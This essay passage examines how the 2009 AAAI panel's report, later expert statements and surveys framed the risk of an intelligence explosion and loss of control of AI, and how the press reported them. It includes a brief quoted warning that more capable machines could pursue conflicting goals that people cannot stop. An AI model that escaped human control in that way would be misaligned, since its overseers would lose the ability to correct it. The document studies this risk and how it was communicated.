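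Two early responses to the story were nearly opposite. The Week's *When robots outsmart us* said that AI "may soon be smarter than us" and that AAAI was considering limits on technology that could "run amok". In the original story, Horvitz had said only that computer scientists must respond to notions of AI running amok. The blogger thought the panel had ignored superhuman AI and looked only at near-term issues, which made the conference sound dull to him. Two weeks later he read the panel's charge on AAAI's website and changed his mind, writing, "They're taking this seriously. I'm impressed."

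The fullest account of the members' opinions is *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), published in *New Scientist* on 27 July. It reports that panel members told the Pasadena conference they all thought human-level AI was possible in principle. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that a runaway chain of self-improving machines would occur "in the foreseeable future", because no existing project looked likely to produce a system that could improve itself. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University said that much AI research aimed to build systems that were good at one narrow task. "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries," he said.

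### The chairs' report

Horvitz and Selman published their interim report in August, after these stories. They didn't mention the coverage, so there is no way to tell whether it affected their wording.

The key passage comes from the subgroup that McAllester chaired. Horvitz and Selman began with "radical" expectations, which for them included both Kurzweil's utopia and the robot revolts of films. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Members still agreed that it was worth finding better ways to understand and verify how complex systems behave. Some also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds of it. The chairs thought technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely such events were.

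The subgroup then proposed telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", sharing the reasons for "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", explaining the benefits of AI and directing attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

Horvitz and Selman did not specify what probability they meant by "low likelihood", or over what period. The phrase also covers both utopia and catastrophe, though someone might find Kurzweil's promises absurd and loss of control merely improbable.

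The chairs also left out a qualification about time. Campbell reported that most members doubted an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future, whereas the chairs reported scepticism about "the prospect" of one. An event can be very unlikely within 20 years and quite likely within 200. The chairs also omitted the members' own estimates for human-level AI, which spanned both periods.

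They also didn't count opinions. "Overall" implies that some members disagreed, but a reader can't tell how many or how strongly. The phrase "comfort of scientists in this realm" also makes the finding sound as if it covered AI researchers in general. AAAI's president had picked the panel's 25 members, and nobody had surveyed the rest of the field.

The subgroup advised sharing the rationale for this comfort, but the report contains very little of it. At most, a reader can gather that progress had been gradual and somewhat disappointing. Campbell's readers got a better argument, that nobody was building anything likely to improve itself. Both arguments concern timing, and neither explains why people could control such a machine if someone built one, which a worried reader would most want to know.

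The recommendations are also in some tension with each other. If researchers still needed to define an intelligence explosion and work out how likely it was, they were in a poor position to assure the public that the likelihood was low. The chairs could fairly reply that scientists often study things they think improbable, but the proposed outreach covered the low likelihood and scientists' comfort and left out the recommendation to investigate further. Members of the public who heard this would have thought the question more settled than some of the panel did.

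The report was also calmer about nearer dangers than The New York Times' story was. Horvitz and Selman warned about malicious software and threats to privacy, but they mentioned the targeting of weapons only as an example of a high-stakes decision. They said nothing about machines destroying jobs, although the panel's members had agreed that this was a legitimate concern.

A final report might have filled some of these gaps, but none seems to have appeared. The chairs called their report interim and said that a final one had not yet been issued. That statement was still there when a book of essays on the singularity reprinted Horvitz and Selman's report in 2012. In 2018, Grosz and Stone referred readers to AAAI's web page for the panel's findings. In 2026 that page still had only the chairs' report, slides from the Pasadena session and a link to the newspaper story.

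### What members said elsewhere

McAllester disagreed with the message that his own subgroup proposed. In July 2009 he discussed the singularity with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who described the conversation in *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester wouldn't commit to a date, but he said the singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

McAllester expected two milestones. The first, which he called "operational sentience", was the point at which people could converse easily with computers. They would notice it when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. The second was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer turns itself into a better computer and then repeats the step. This is essentially Good's intelligence explosion. He thought machines would match people at everything only after the chain reaction. Chatbots such as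 ChatGPT reached something close to his first milestone within 15 years.

Fortnow himself thought that the singularity would never come, because people have self-awareness and kinds of reasoning that no computer can have. The panel could not have offered this as reassurance, since its members had unanimously accepted that human-level AI was possible. People who agree that a risk is low may have incompatible reasons for thinking so, and a summary that omits the reasons also hides that disagreement.

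McAllester later repeated his dissent in writing. Someone emailed him to ask whether the panel had made any progress in "sharing the rationale", and quoted his reply, with his permission, in a comment on an internet forum. McAllester wrote that many people had supported the report's wording, but that he thought it wrong to rule out an AI chain reaction within a few decades. He added that he was trying his hardest to make it happen. This evidence is second-hand, but it agrees with what Fortnow had heard from him.

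The same comment quotes a radio interview with Horvitz. He doubted that a virtual receptionist like the one he was building could lead to something that takes over the world, and compared the idea to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. The reporter asked if that meant he thought the singularity was ridiculous. Horvitz answered, "Well, no," and said that there had been "a mix of views" and that he had "mixed feelings" himself.

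None of this shows that the chairs misreported the majority view. McAllester confirmed that many members backed the wording. Horvitz was summarising a group, and he voiced his own doubts publicly on the radio. But the report left out the minority view. The omission is more serious than usual because the dissenter chaired the subgroup that had studied the question, and readers would naturally have assumed that he shared its conclusion.

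McAllester's dissent was about likelihood, however, and these remarks don't show that he was afraid. He was trying to bring about the chain reaction. Readers of a fuller report would have learned that some experts expected machines to surpass people fairly soon, but not necessarily that those experts expected a disaster.

The newspaper headline and the report therefore misled in opposite directions. People who saw only the headline would have thought that leading scientists feared being outsmarted by machines, when most of them doubted that this would happen any time soon. People who read only the report would have thought that the experts were comfortable, and would not have learned that their forecasts for human-level AI differed by a factor of 50. The newspaper article corrected much of the error in its headline, but the rest of the report did not correct the impression it gave.

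### Replies to the panel

Some readers objected to the report's calm tone. A year later, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, quoted the sentence about low likelihood and counted the panel among several voices trying to soothe a public frightened by films. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) thought that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He was willing to grant that such machines would serve humans, "but not necessarily all humans".

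Hibbard feared mass unemployment, robot armies that would make dictators impossible to overthrow, and a society in which the rich could buy larger artificial brains and use them to become even richer. Someone could accept everything the panel said about loss of control and still find these dangers alarming. He wanted a public debate that didn't rely on film plots or on assurances that humans were in charge.

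The 2012 reprint included two replies. In one, Itamar Arel, who worked on machine learning, argued that the report reflected the field's disappointment at having waited so long for a breakthrough. Researchers who had seen decades of slow progress naturally expected more of it. But he wrote that a breakthrough might come in the "not so distant future" and pointed to deep machine learning, which used layered networks inspired by the brain's cortex, as promising. He thought researchers should assume human-level AI was plausible and ask how long people would have before they could no longer control its development. He wrote that simply dismissing such scenarios might one day prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

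Arel chose his example well, because deep learning later transformed the field. His argument shows that slow past progress was weak evidence about the future, but not that catastrophe was likely, and he offered no estimate. He was a little unfair to the panel if he meant that it had simply dismissed the subject, since some members had asked for more research.

Vinge did not object strongly, although the report expressed scepticism about the event he had made famous. He listed points that he especially agreed with. One was that AI research is only part of a much larger effort, because demand for better computing, communication and automation comes from almost every direction. Another was the value of improving how people and machines work together. He considered this, along with continued discussion, the most important measure for a good outcome.

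Vinge also thought the singularity was very different from climate change, because people discuss it only partly to avoid disaster. "No one need cry in the wilderness for help on this," he wrote, because more and more people would get involved, mostly for happy reasons. He didn't endorse the claim of low likelihood. Like McAllester, he took the singularity seriously without sounding alarmed.

### How opinion changed

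About five years after the panel met, Selman described it again in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk. He wrote that members generally felt in 2009 that AI needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". They had found the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

That is a more modest position than the one in the report he co-wrote, since a person can think a danger isn't urgent without thinking it improbable. Later events may have changed how Selman remembered the discussion, but if he remembered it accurately, the panel's advice to the public went further than what its members agreed on.

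He wrote that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers by the time of the talk. The main cause was that machine perception had begun to work after more than 50 years of effort. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, planning and learning that assumed something else would supply a description of the world, but robots could not really see or hear. Even Stanley, the driverless car that panel member Sebastian Thrun had worked on, drove "blind" in 2005. Once computers could recognise images and speech, researchers could connect these methods to the real world.

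Deep learning had made the difference. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, and all they had needed was several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman noted that the field had not predicted this success and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks. More of his colleagues now saw human-level AI approaching, but they had not agreed on what to do about it. He also gave a better reason than the 2009 report did for thinking the recombinant DNA precedent a poor guide. The biologists could reduce their risk by physically containing experiments and banning certain ones, but the technology behind an AI weapon, such as face recognition, also has ordinary uses and is already widespread.

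Horvitz, too, treated the question as open and was sincerely interested in the answer. In 2014 he helped found the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, which grew out of the panel and commissions a report roughly every five years. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) included loss of control among its topics and asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might arise and what could make them less likely. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote. He also wanted to protect the field, and asked whether premature fear might slow or shut down valuable research.

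Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee overseeing the Stanford study, summarised the 2009 panel for a conference in 2015. Her slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, list among the panel's findings that the AI community held different opinions about loss of control and about utopian or dystopian futures. They also mention technical surprises that might cause a jump in capabilities, with deep learning as the example. Neither finding is in the interim report. Perhaps the members discussed both in 2009 and the chairs left them out, but the deep learning example, at least, may reflect hindsight.

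The members' views diverged. Etzioni dismissed the fear of machine intelligence as a "Frankenstein complex", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018 that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". In the Stanford study's first report, published in 2016, Stone's panel had deliberately given little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, in order to be balanced and sober. Horvitz helped to gather some 40 scientists and other experts in Arizona, where teams of attackers and defenders worked through the worst things that AI might do, the NZ Herald reported. In 2026 he signed the call for governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

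### What can be said for the panel

Scepticism about an early intelligence explosion was reasonable on the evidence available in 2009. Computers struggled to tell everyday objects apart. Researchers had been promising human-level AI since the 1950s and had repeatedly failed to deliver it. No known system was close to improving itself, and the people who warned about an intelligence explosion had no experimental evidence. The panel could hardly have been expected to foresee the success of a technique that many specialists had given up on. If "foreseeable future" meant ten years, the majority was right. Even the shortest estimate Campbell reported for human-level AI, 20 years, extends to 2029.

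The members also judged the nearer dangers well. They expected criminals to use AI to impersonate people and exploit personal data, and Mitchell reasoned that if researchers could build such a virus, organised crime could too. Their call for better ways to verify what complex systems will do would fit into a list of AI safety research priorities today. Horvitz warned in *New Scientist* that people were close to creating systems too complex and opaque to understand. He had persuaded two dozen leading researchers to spend months on long-term risk when most of the field regarded it as a subject for fiction.

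This defence works better for the majority's forecast than for the report. The chairs did not need to foresee deep learning to record that members disagreed. They could have written that most of the panel doubted an intelligence explosion would come in the foreseeable future, that estimates for human-level AI ran from 20 to 1,000 years, and that the chair of the relevant subgroup thought a chain reaction possible within decades. Members had told an audience in Pasadena the first two of these facts a month before the report came out.

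## How the press covers expert meetings and joint statements

In 2009 a story about a mostly unalarmed panel ran under an alarming headline. Researchers have since held larger meetings and signed more dramatic statements. Several of the agreed texts are public, so we can compare them with the press coverage.

### From the meeting to the reader

Reporters seldom sit in on the discussion, so they rely on whoever briefs them, usually an organiser, a press officer or a participant who is happy to talk. Organisers often send out their text in advance and ask reporters to hold the story until a set time. This gives reporters time to call other people for comment, but they see the organisers' summary first, and participants who disagreed with the outcome have no press officer to put their view to reporters.

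Companies give reporters many occasions to write about AI. A 2018 study of British coverage found that nearly 60% of news articles on AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources in those articles came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, so the proportions may have changed. Still, when chief executives warn of catastrophe, they are speaking to reporters who already cover their companies.

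The reporter then has to reduce hours of talk to one or two quotations. A good quotation is short and definite, and preferably comes from someone readers have heard of. "AI could kill us all" and "it's a dead end" are both short and definite. "Probably not soon, but we should study it" is longer and more tentative, although it may describe the meeting better. Reporters therefore favour confident speakers over hesitant ones, whichever side they are on.

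At most news organisations an editor writes the headline, and someone else may choose the picture. The first details they cut are the probability, the time period and qualifiers such as "some members". Careful wording later in the article doesn't help readers who stop at the picture, such as the one of a robot that The New York Times ran in 2009.

Other outlets then rewrite the first story, often without speaking to anyone who was there. They reuse its quotations and sometimes its mistakes. A reader who sees the same claim on five websites may think that five reporters checked it, even though all five versions come from one interview.

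### False balance and its opposite

False balance is coverage that gives two positions equal standing when the evidence, or expert opinion, heavily favors one side. The usual example is coverage of climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied articles that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming, although climate scientists by then largely agreed that people were contributing to it.

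Existential risk from AI is a harder case because researchers really disagree about it. A television debate between one worried guest and one unworried guest would be a fair picture if half of researchers feared extinction, but if only 5% did, it would make the fear look ten times as common as it is. Journalists rarely know which figure is closer to the truth. A minority can also have the better arguments, so the number of researchers on each side doesn't settle how much space each deserves.

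The opposite fault is presenting one camp as the whole field. A reporter can do this without misquoting anyone, by putting "AI experts say" above the views of three experts who agree.

Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research lab Cohere for AI at the time, made this complaint the day after the extinction statement of May 2023. She told VentureBeat that people were treating existential risk "as if it's the dominant view of this technology". She said it had been a "fringe topic" at a large machine learning conference earlier that month, and that the few researchers who raised it felt marginalised. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said that the press often reported existential threats as fact. But VentureBeat came close to the same fault in the other direction when it relied on a few interviews to tell readers that most AI researchers were not highly concerned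 about existential risk.

Joint statements make one-sided coverage more likely because the press treats signing as news, but not declining to sign. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that he found it "tempting" to draft a counter-letter in 2023, but he decided to get on with his work instead. Reporters therefore had hundreds of names supporting one side and no comparable document from the other.

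### Puerto Rico, 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought together AI researchers, company founders, economists and lawyers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The organisers kept journalists out and asked participants not to attribute remarks to one another, so reporters worked mainly from an open letter the institute published soon afterwards.

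The letter was mild. Its signatories described the potential benefits of AI as huge and recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". They came closest to a warning when they mentioned avoiding "potential pitfalls". Stuart Russell and two colleagues compiled an accompanying list of research priorities, which included unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, ways to check that software does what its designers intended, and the control of machines more capable than people. They argued that the last of these was worth studying because even a small chance of trouble justified a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

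CNET's headline was "Artificial intelligence experts sign open letter to protect mankind from machines". The BBC's was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", which was nearly the reverse of the truth. The signatories had asked for more research and had not promised to restrain any.

Two famous signatories help to explain these headlines. Stephen Hawking had told the BBC a few weeks earlier that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". A journalist who saw both names on a letter about AI could easily assume that it repeated their warnings. But people could sign it without sharing their view. Horvitz and Selman signed, and so did Tom Dietterich, the 2009 panelist who had doubted that the singularity was the biggest worry. Anyone who trusted the 2015 headlines would have counted Dietterich among the alarmed, but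 in 2023 he told VentureBeat that he was "baffled" by the prominent people who had signed the extinction statement.

### Bletchley Park, 2023

The British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Diplomats had already negotiated the summit's main text, the Bletchley Declaration, and the government released it on the first day. The first news stories therefore described what 28 countries and the European Union had agreed beforehand, rather than what the delegates concluded from their discussions.

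The governments wrote that the most capable AI models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, but not extinction.

The Guardian's headline was "UK, US, EU and China sign declaration of AI's 'catastrophic' danger", while Reuters wrote more plainly that Britain had published a declaration on AI safety. The Guardian picked the strongest word in the document and dropped "potential", but "catastrophic" was the governments' own word, and the newspaper put it in quotation marks. Such selection is ordinary, and neither headline seriously misled anyone about what the governments had signed. A reader could still have taken "catastrophic" to mean the end of humanity, which is more than the governments had agreed.

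Critics objected mainly to the summit's priorities. More than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups told Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, in a letter that the summit was a missed opportunity because it neglected people AI was already affecting. In a speech in London on the first day, Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, asked whether losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for an old person. The press also covered these objections, so the public heard that the agenda was in dispute.

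### The AAAI survey, 2025

In March 2025 AAAI published the report of another presidential panel, this one on the future of AI research. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, had chosen 24 experienced researchers for the panel. They included Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich, Etzioni, Stone and Tambe, who had all served on the 2009 panel. The panel also surveyed AAAI's wider community, and 475 people responded (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds of them worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Just over half were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

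One result spread much more widely than the others: 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Van der Weij, who posted the main findings on an online forum, words the question this way. "Scaling up" means using more computing power and data, so the respondents were judging one route to AGI. They were not asked whether AGI was possible, when it might arrive by some other route or whether it would be dangerous.

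The news stories varied in how closely they kept to this:

- Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, an article for Futurism whose headline continued "Into a Dead End", described the question accurately in his second paragraph. But the headline turned a forecast about a technique into a verdict on the industry's spending.
- Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* referred to "a panel of hundreds", which merged the 24 panelists with the survey's respondents. It also reported that 76% thought scaling "will not be sufficient", when they had called success unlikely.
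- The Decoder put language models in its headline, although the question covered every current approach.
- RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) drew nearly the opposite mood from the same survey. It put more weight on the respondents' preference for developing AI carefully.

The number of people behind the 76% is also less certain than these stories suggest. Gizmodo wrote of "76% of 475 respondents", but AAAI let people choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. In the chapter on ethics and safety, AAAI printed figures such as 49.38% and 71.88%, which match 79 and 115 people out of 160. If the questions on AGI worked the same way, the 76% came from fewer than 475 people, who had a particular interest in the subject.

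RTInsights ran into this problem with another result. It wrote that more than 60% of "those surveyed" thought human-level reasoning would need a blend of neural networks and symbolic AI, which works with explicit logical rules. AAAI's figure was 61.8% of the about 260 people who had chosen to answer that section, which would be roughly 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. AAAI itself loosely called them "survey participants", so a journalist could hardly have noticed the difference.

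Russell told *New Scientist* that the industry's vast investments in scaling "always seemed to me to be misplaced". Landymore and TechSpot both reprinted the remark. Russell, one of the panelists, was giving his own opinion of the spending, but beside the 76% his remark reads like a summary of the respondents' views.

Readers who learned from the quotation that Russell considers scaling misplaced might also have wrongly concluded that he isn't worried about powerful AI. Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, who chaired the report's chapter on ethics and safety, wrote there that machines more capable than people would very likely end up pursuing goals that conflict with ours, and that people would be unable to stop them. They added that colleagues rarely spoke this way because the field, after several "winters" caused by overpromising, had "learned to be careful and avoid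 speculating about the future". Neither Futurism nor Gizmodo mentioned the chapter's warning, which is much blunter than anything in the 2009 report.

Gizmodo did better on hype. It reported that 79% of respondents said public perceptions of AI's capabilities did not match reality. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who chaired that chapter, told Gizmodo that much public discussion accepted the hype. But Henry Kautz, another panelist, said that most people, including most AI researchers, underestimated the best systems, and that perception lagged "about a year or two behind the technology". Either view fits the majority answer, so by quoting both men, Gizmodo let readers see that the 79% could include people who thought AI was overestimated and people who thought it was underestimated.

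### How much coverage goes to extinction

Individual stories can't show how often the press writes about existential risk. For that, researchers count articles. The broadest recent count comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, picked out the 16,312 that described negative effects of AI, summarised those effects and sorted them into categories. The researchers reported the six categories that the model recognised best:

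| Category | What it includes | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | job losses, election manipulation, harm to journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | over-reliance, mental health, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | child abuse images, sexual deepfakes, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | human extinction, loss of control, AI working against human interests | 7.2% |
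| Environmental | energy, water, mining | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, a seventh as many as societal risk and fewer than 3% of all the AI articles collected. An article could fall into more than one category. Existential risk was most common in European and Middle Eastern outlets (9.0%) and least common in African ones. Outlets that a media-rating website classed as right-biased mentioned it more often than left-biased ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

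These figures are rough. When two of the researchers checked the model against 1,060 summaries they had sorted by hand, it did only moderately well overall. In some of the categories they kept, more than a third of its labels differed from theirs, though in many of those cases both labels were plausible. The boundaries between categories are also debatable. For example, an article about AI causing people to lose control of the financial system counted as societal. Paywalls and dead links blocked almost three-quarters of the articles the team tried to download, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented.

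The same team made a second count in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), sorting 12,385 articles from six countries, over the same period, into seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the United States, 20.0% of the articles fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that combines extinction with everyday unreliability. Within it, right-biased American outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-biased ones complained that ChatGPT's safeguards were easy to break. The catalogue has no separate category for existential risk, so the 20.0% doesn't show how much of the coverage concerned extinction, though people could easily misread it as a much higher figure than the first count.

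In both counts, present harms received much more coverage than existential risk. In the six countries, 25% to 45% of the articles covered inequality, jobs, the environment and similar matters, and 31% to 39% covered deliberate misuse. The two studies drew on the same news database, so the second adds detail but doesn't independently confirm the first.

### Did talk of extinction dominate in 2023?

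If Hooker and her colleagues meant that most articles about the harms of AI concerned extinction, the counts show that they were wrong about the period as a whole, but they may have been right about the weeks in which they spoke. The team's corpus covers 34 months and averages about 480 articles on harms a month. If extinction had featured in half of those articles in one month and about 6% in the rest of the period, the overall share would still be 7.2%. The researchers published no monthly figures, so their study can't rule out such a burst around the extinction statement.

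Counting articles also ignores prominence, since a front-page story about the end of humanity counts the same as a passing mention in the last paragraph of a business report. Columbia University researchers found in May 2023 that early coverage of ChatGPT had swung between extreme utopias and dystopias, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Freethink also cites a study of British headlines from early 2023 that found they were often sensational and tended towards warnings. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who later helped to produce the 7.2% figure, spoke at the time of the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI. His remark and the later figure could both be right, because headlines can be sensational even when most articles are about jobs and privacy.

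Hooker objected that people treated existential risk as the dominant view, and Riedl's remark about threats "reported as fact" is a similar complaint. Counting topics doesn't test these complaints, because a topic can fill 7% of the coverage while each of those articles implies that most experts are frightened. Someone would have to read the 1,180 articles and record whether they mentioned that other researchers disagreed. Allaham and his colleagues only counted topics.

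Article counts only partly support the complaint that extinction crowds out present harms. Jobs, elections, privacy and discrimination all received far more coverage than extinction. But existential risk, which is still hypothetical, appeared in almost as many articles as child abuse images and other harmful content, and in nearly four times as many as environmental damage, so critics who work on those two subjects have stronger grounds for complaint. These counts don't show whether warnings of extinction make readers care less about present harms. A study that the University of Zurich publicised in 2025 found that awareness of those harms persisted.

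### Did it fade before 2026?

By the spring of 2026 some people thought existential risk had almost vanished from public discussion. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recalled the open letters and worried scientists of 2023 and concluded that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world". But the piece introduced an interview with Nate Soares, who had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky the year before, so the discussion can't have stopped completely. The centre also wrote that more than 30,000 "experts" had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but anyone could sign it, and many who did were not experts.

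Some of those who feared extinction had also noticed a change. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes the opening of its author's article for *MIT Technology Review*: "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer." The article was part of a series on correcting the hype about AI, and it consisted of interviews with people who were still worried. The editor evidently believed that attention had moved on, since the piece was about how this group felt afterwards, but the piece itself added to the coverage.

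Three weeks after the centre announced that the conversation had ended, Kayser-Bril (2026) described it as ongoing in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He heads the journalism team at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. He argues that AI companies have drawn attention to future catastrophe since 2023 so that politicians will worry less about discrimination and deepfakes. His best example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the words of the extinction statement in September 2023 and praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later. This shows that the warning reached a powerful politician, but not that companies intended it as a distraction. If they did hope to distract the press, the counts suggest that they mostly failed.

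Neither the centre nor Kayser-Bril counted any articles. The two counts by Allaham and his colleagues stop in October 2024, so they can't show whether coverage of extinction fell in 2025 or how far it rose after Coxon resigned in September 2026. The surge that month was plain to anyone who followed the news, but there may have been more coverage before it than people noticed. In 2023 the warnings came with open letters and famous signatories, which readers remember. They are much less likely to remember articles that mention extinction in the ninth paragraph, even if newspapers print many of them.

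## How survey questions change what experts appear to think

In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London asked AI researchers around the world an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of the answers named existential risk, as O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Five months later AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Half of the respondents said 10% or more. A newspaper could truthfully report that the profession is calm or that it is alarmed, depending on which survey it cited.

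### A top worry is not a probability

The UCL team emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. It analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires, 3,718 of which included an answer to the open question. The team sorted these answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%), while existential risk got 3.4%.

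No category reached 11%, so a low percentage means little here. Only 4.5% of the answers mentioned bias, 1.3% mentioned environmental harm and 0.9% mentioned fraud, but it doesn't follow that 99% of AI researchers are unconcerned about fraud. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, drew that kind of conclusion about extinction. She answered the question in her title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not". The answers show that few researchers put the threat first, but not how many are concerned about it.

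The result also depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although AI Impacts groups permanent disempowerment with extinction. Together, the three categories cover at most 8.4% of the answers, since one answer could fall into several, so existential risk was a minority's top worry even under the broader definition. Merging categories enlarges other worries too. Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned at least one of four categories about how people use AI, such as malicious use and overuse.

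When people choose their greatest worry, they weigh how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it might come, and their answer doesn't show how much each of these counted. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 10%, but all name criminal misuse of AI as their top worry because they are certain it will happen next year. UCL would record 0% for existential risk, while AI Impacts would record a median of 10%. If another 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 1%, but all named it first because nothing else would be as terrible, UCL would record 100% and AI Impacts a median of 1%.

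O'Donovan and his colleagues weren't trying to measure probability. They think asking researchers for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of their opinions, and wrongly treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future. Those are reasonable grounds for asking about worries instead, but the answers aren't evidence that researchers think extinction is unlikely.

AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns much as UCL's did. In the December 2024 survey, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The figure for powerful AI with badly set goals was 46%. The two surveys therefore conflict much less than their headlines suggest. The 46% is still far above UCL's 3%, mainly because AI Impacts let respondents express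 concern about several things at once.

### Asking for a number

AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

Each respondent gets one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version adds "within the next 100 years", and a third asks only about catastrophes that happen because people can't control advanced AI. In a separate question, all respondents rate how good or bad the effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be. HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The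 worst option is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

In 2023 the median answer was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the version about control. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. By December 2024 the median on the general version had risen from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

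The mean is higher than the median, at 16.2% on the general version in 2023 and 18.3% in 2024. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, while a few very high answers can pull up the mean. If five researchers say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%, though neither number describes what all five think. IFLScience's story on the 2023 round called the survey's 5% median a "mean prediction", when the true mean was more than three times as high.

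Researchers' median estimate of the danger doubled between the two rounds, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share giving 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half. Fear increased, but probably by much less than the median did.

A researcher who gives a high probability of catastrophe may still be hopeful. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put at least a 5% chance on extremely bad outcomes. A reporter could describe this group as optimists or as researchers who see a serious chance of catastrophe.

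### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, the median was 10% for the version about losing control of AI and 5% for the version about AI advances in general. These medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way in which AI might cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Mentioning a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. This effect can double the median, so it matters whenever somebody quotes "5%" or "10%" as the profession's opinion.

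The wording matters even more for dates. In the 2024 round, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, they answered 2098. The questions are similar, since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, but the answers are 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't fully understand why.

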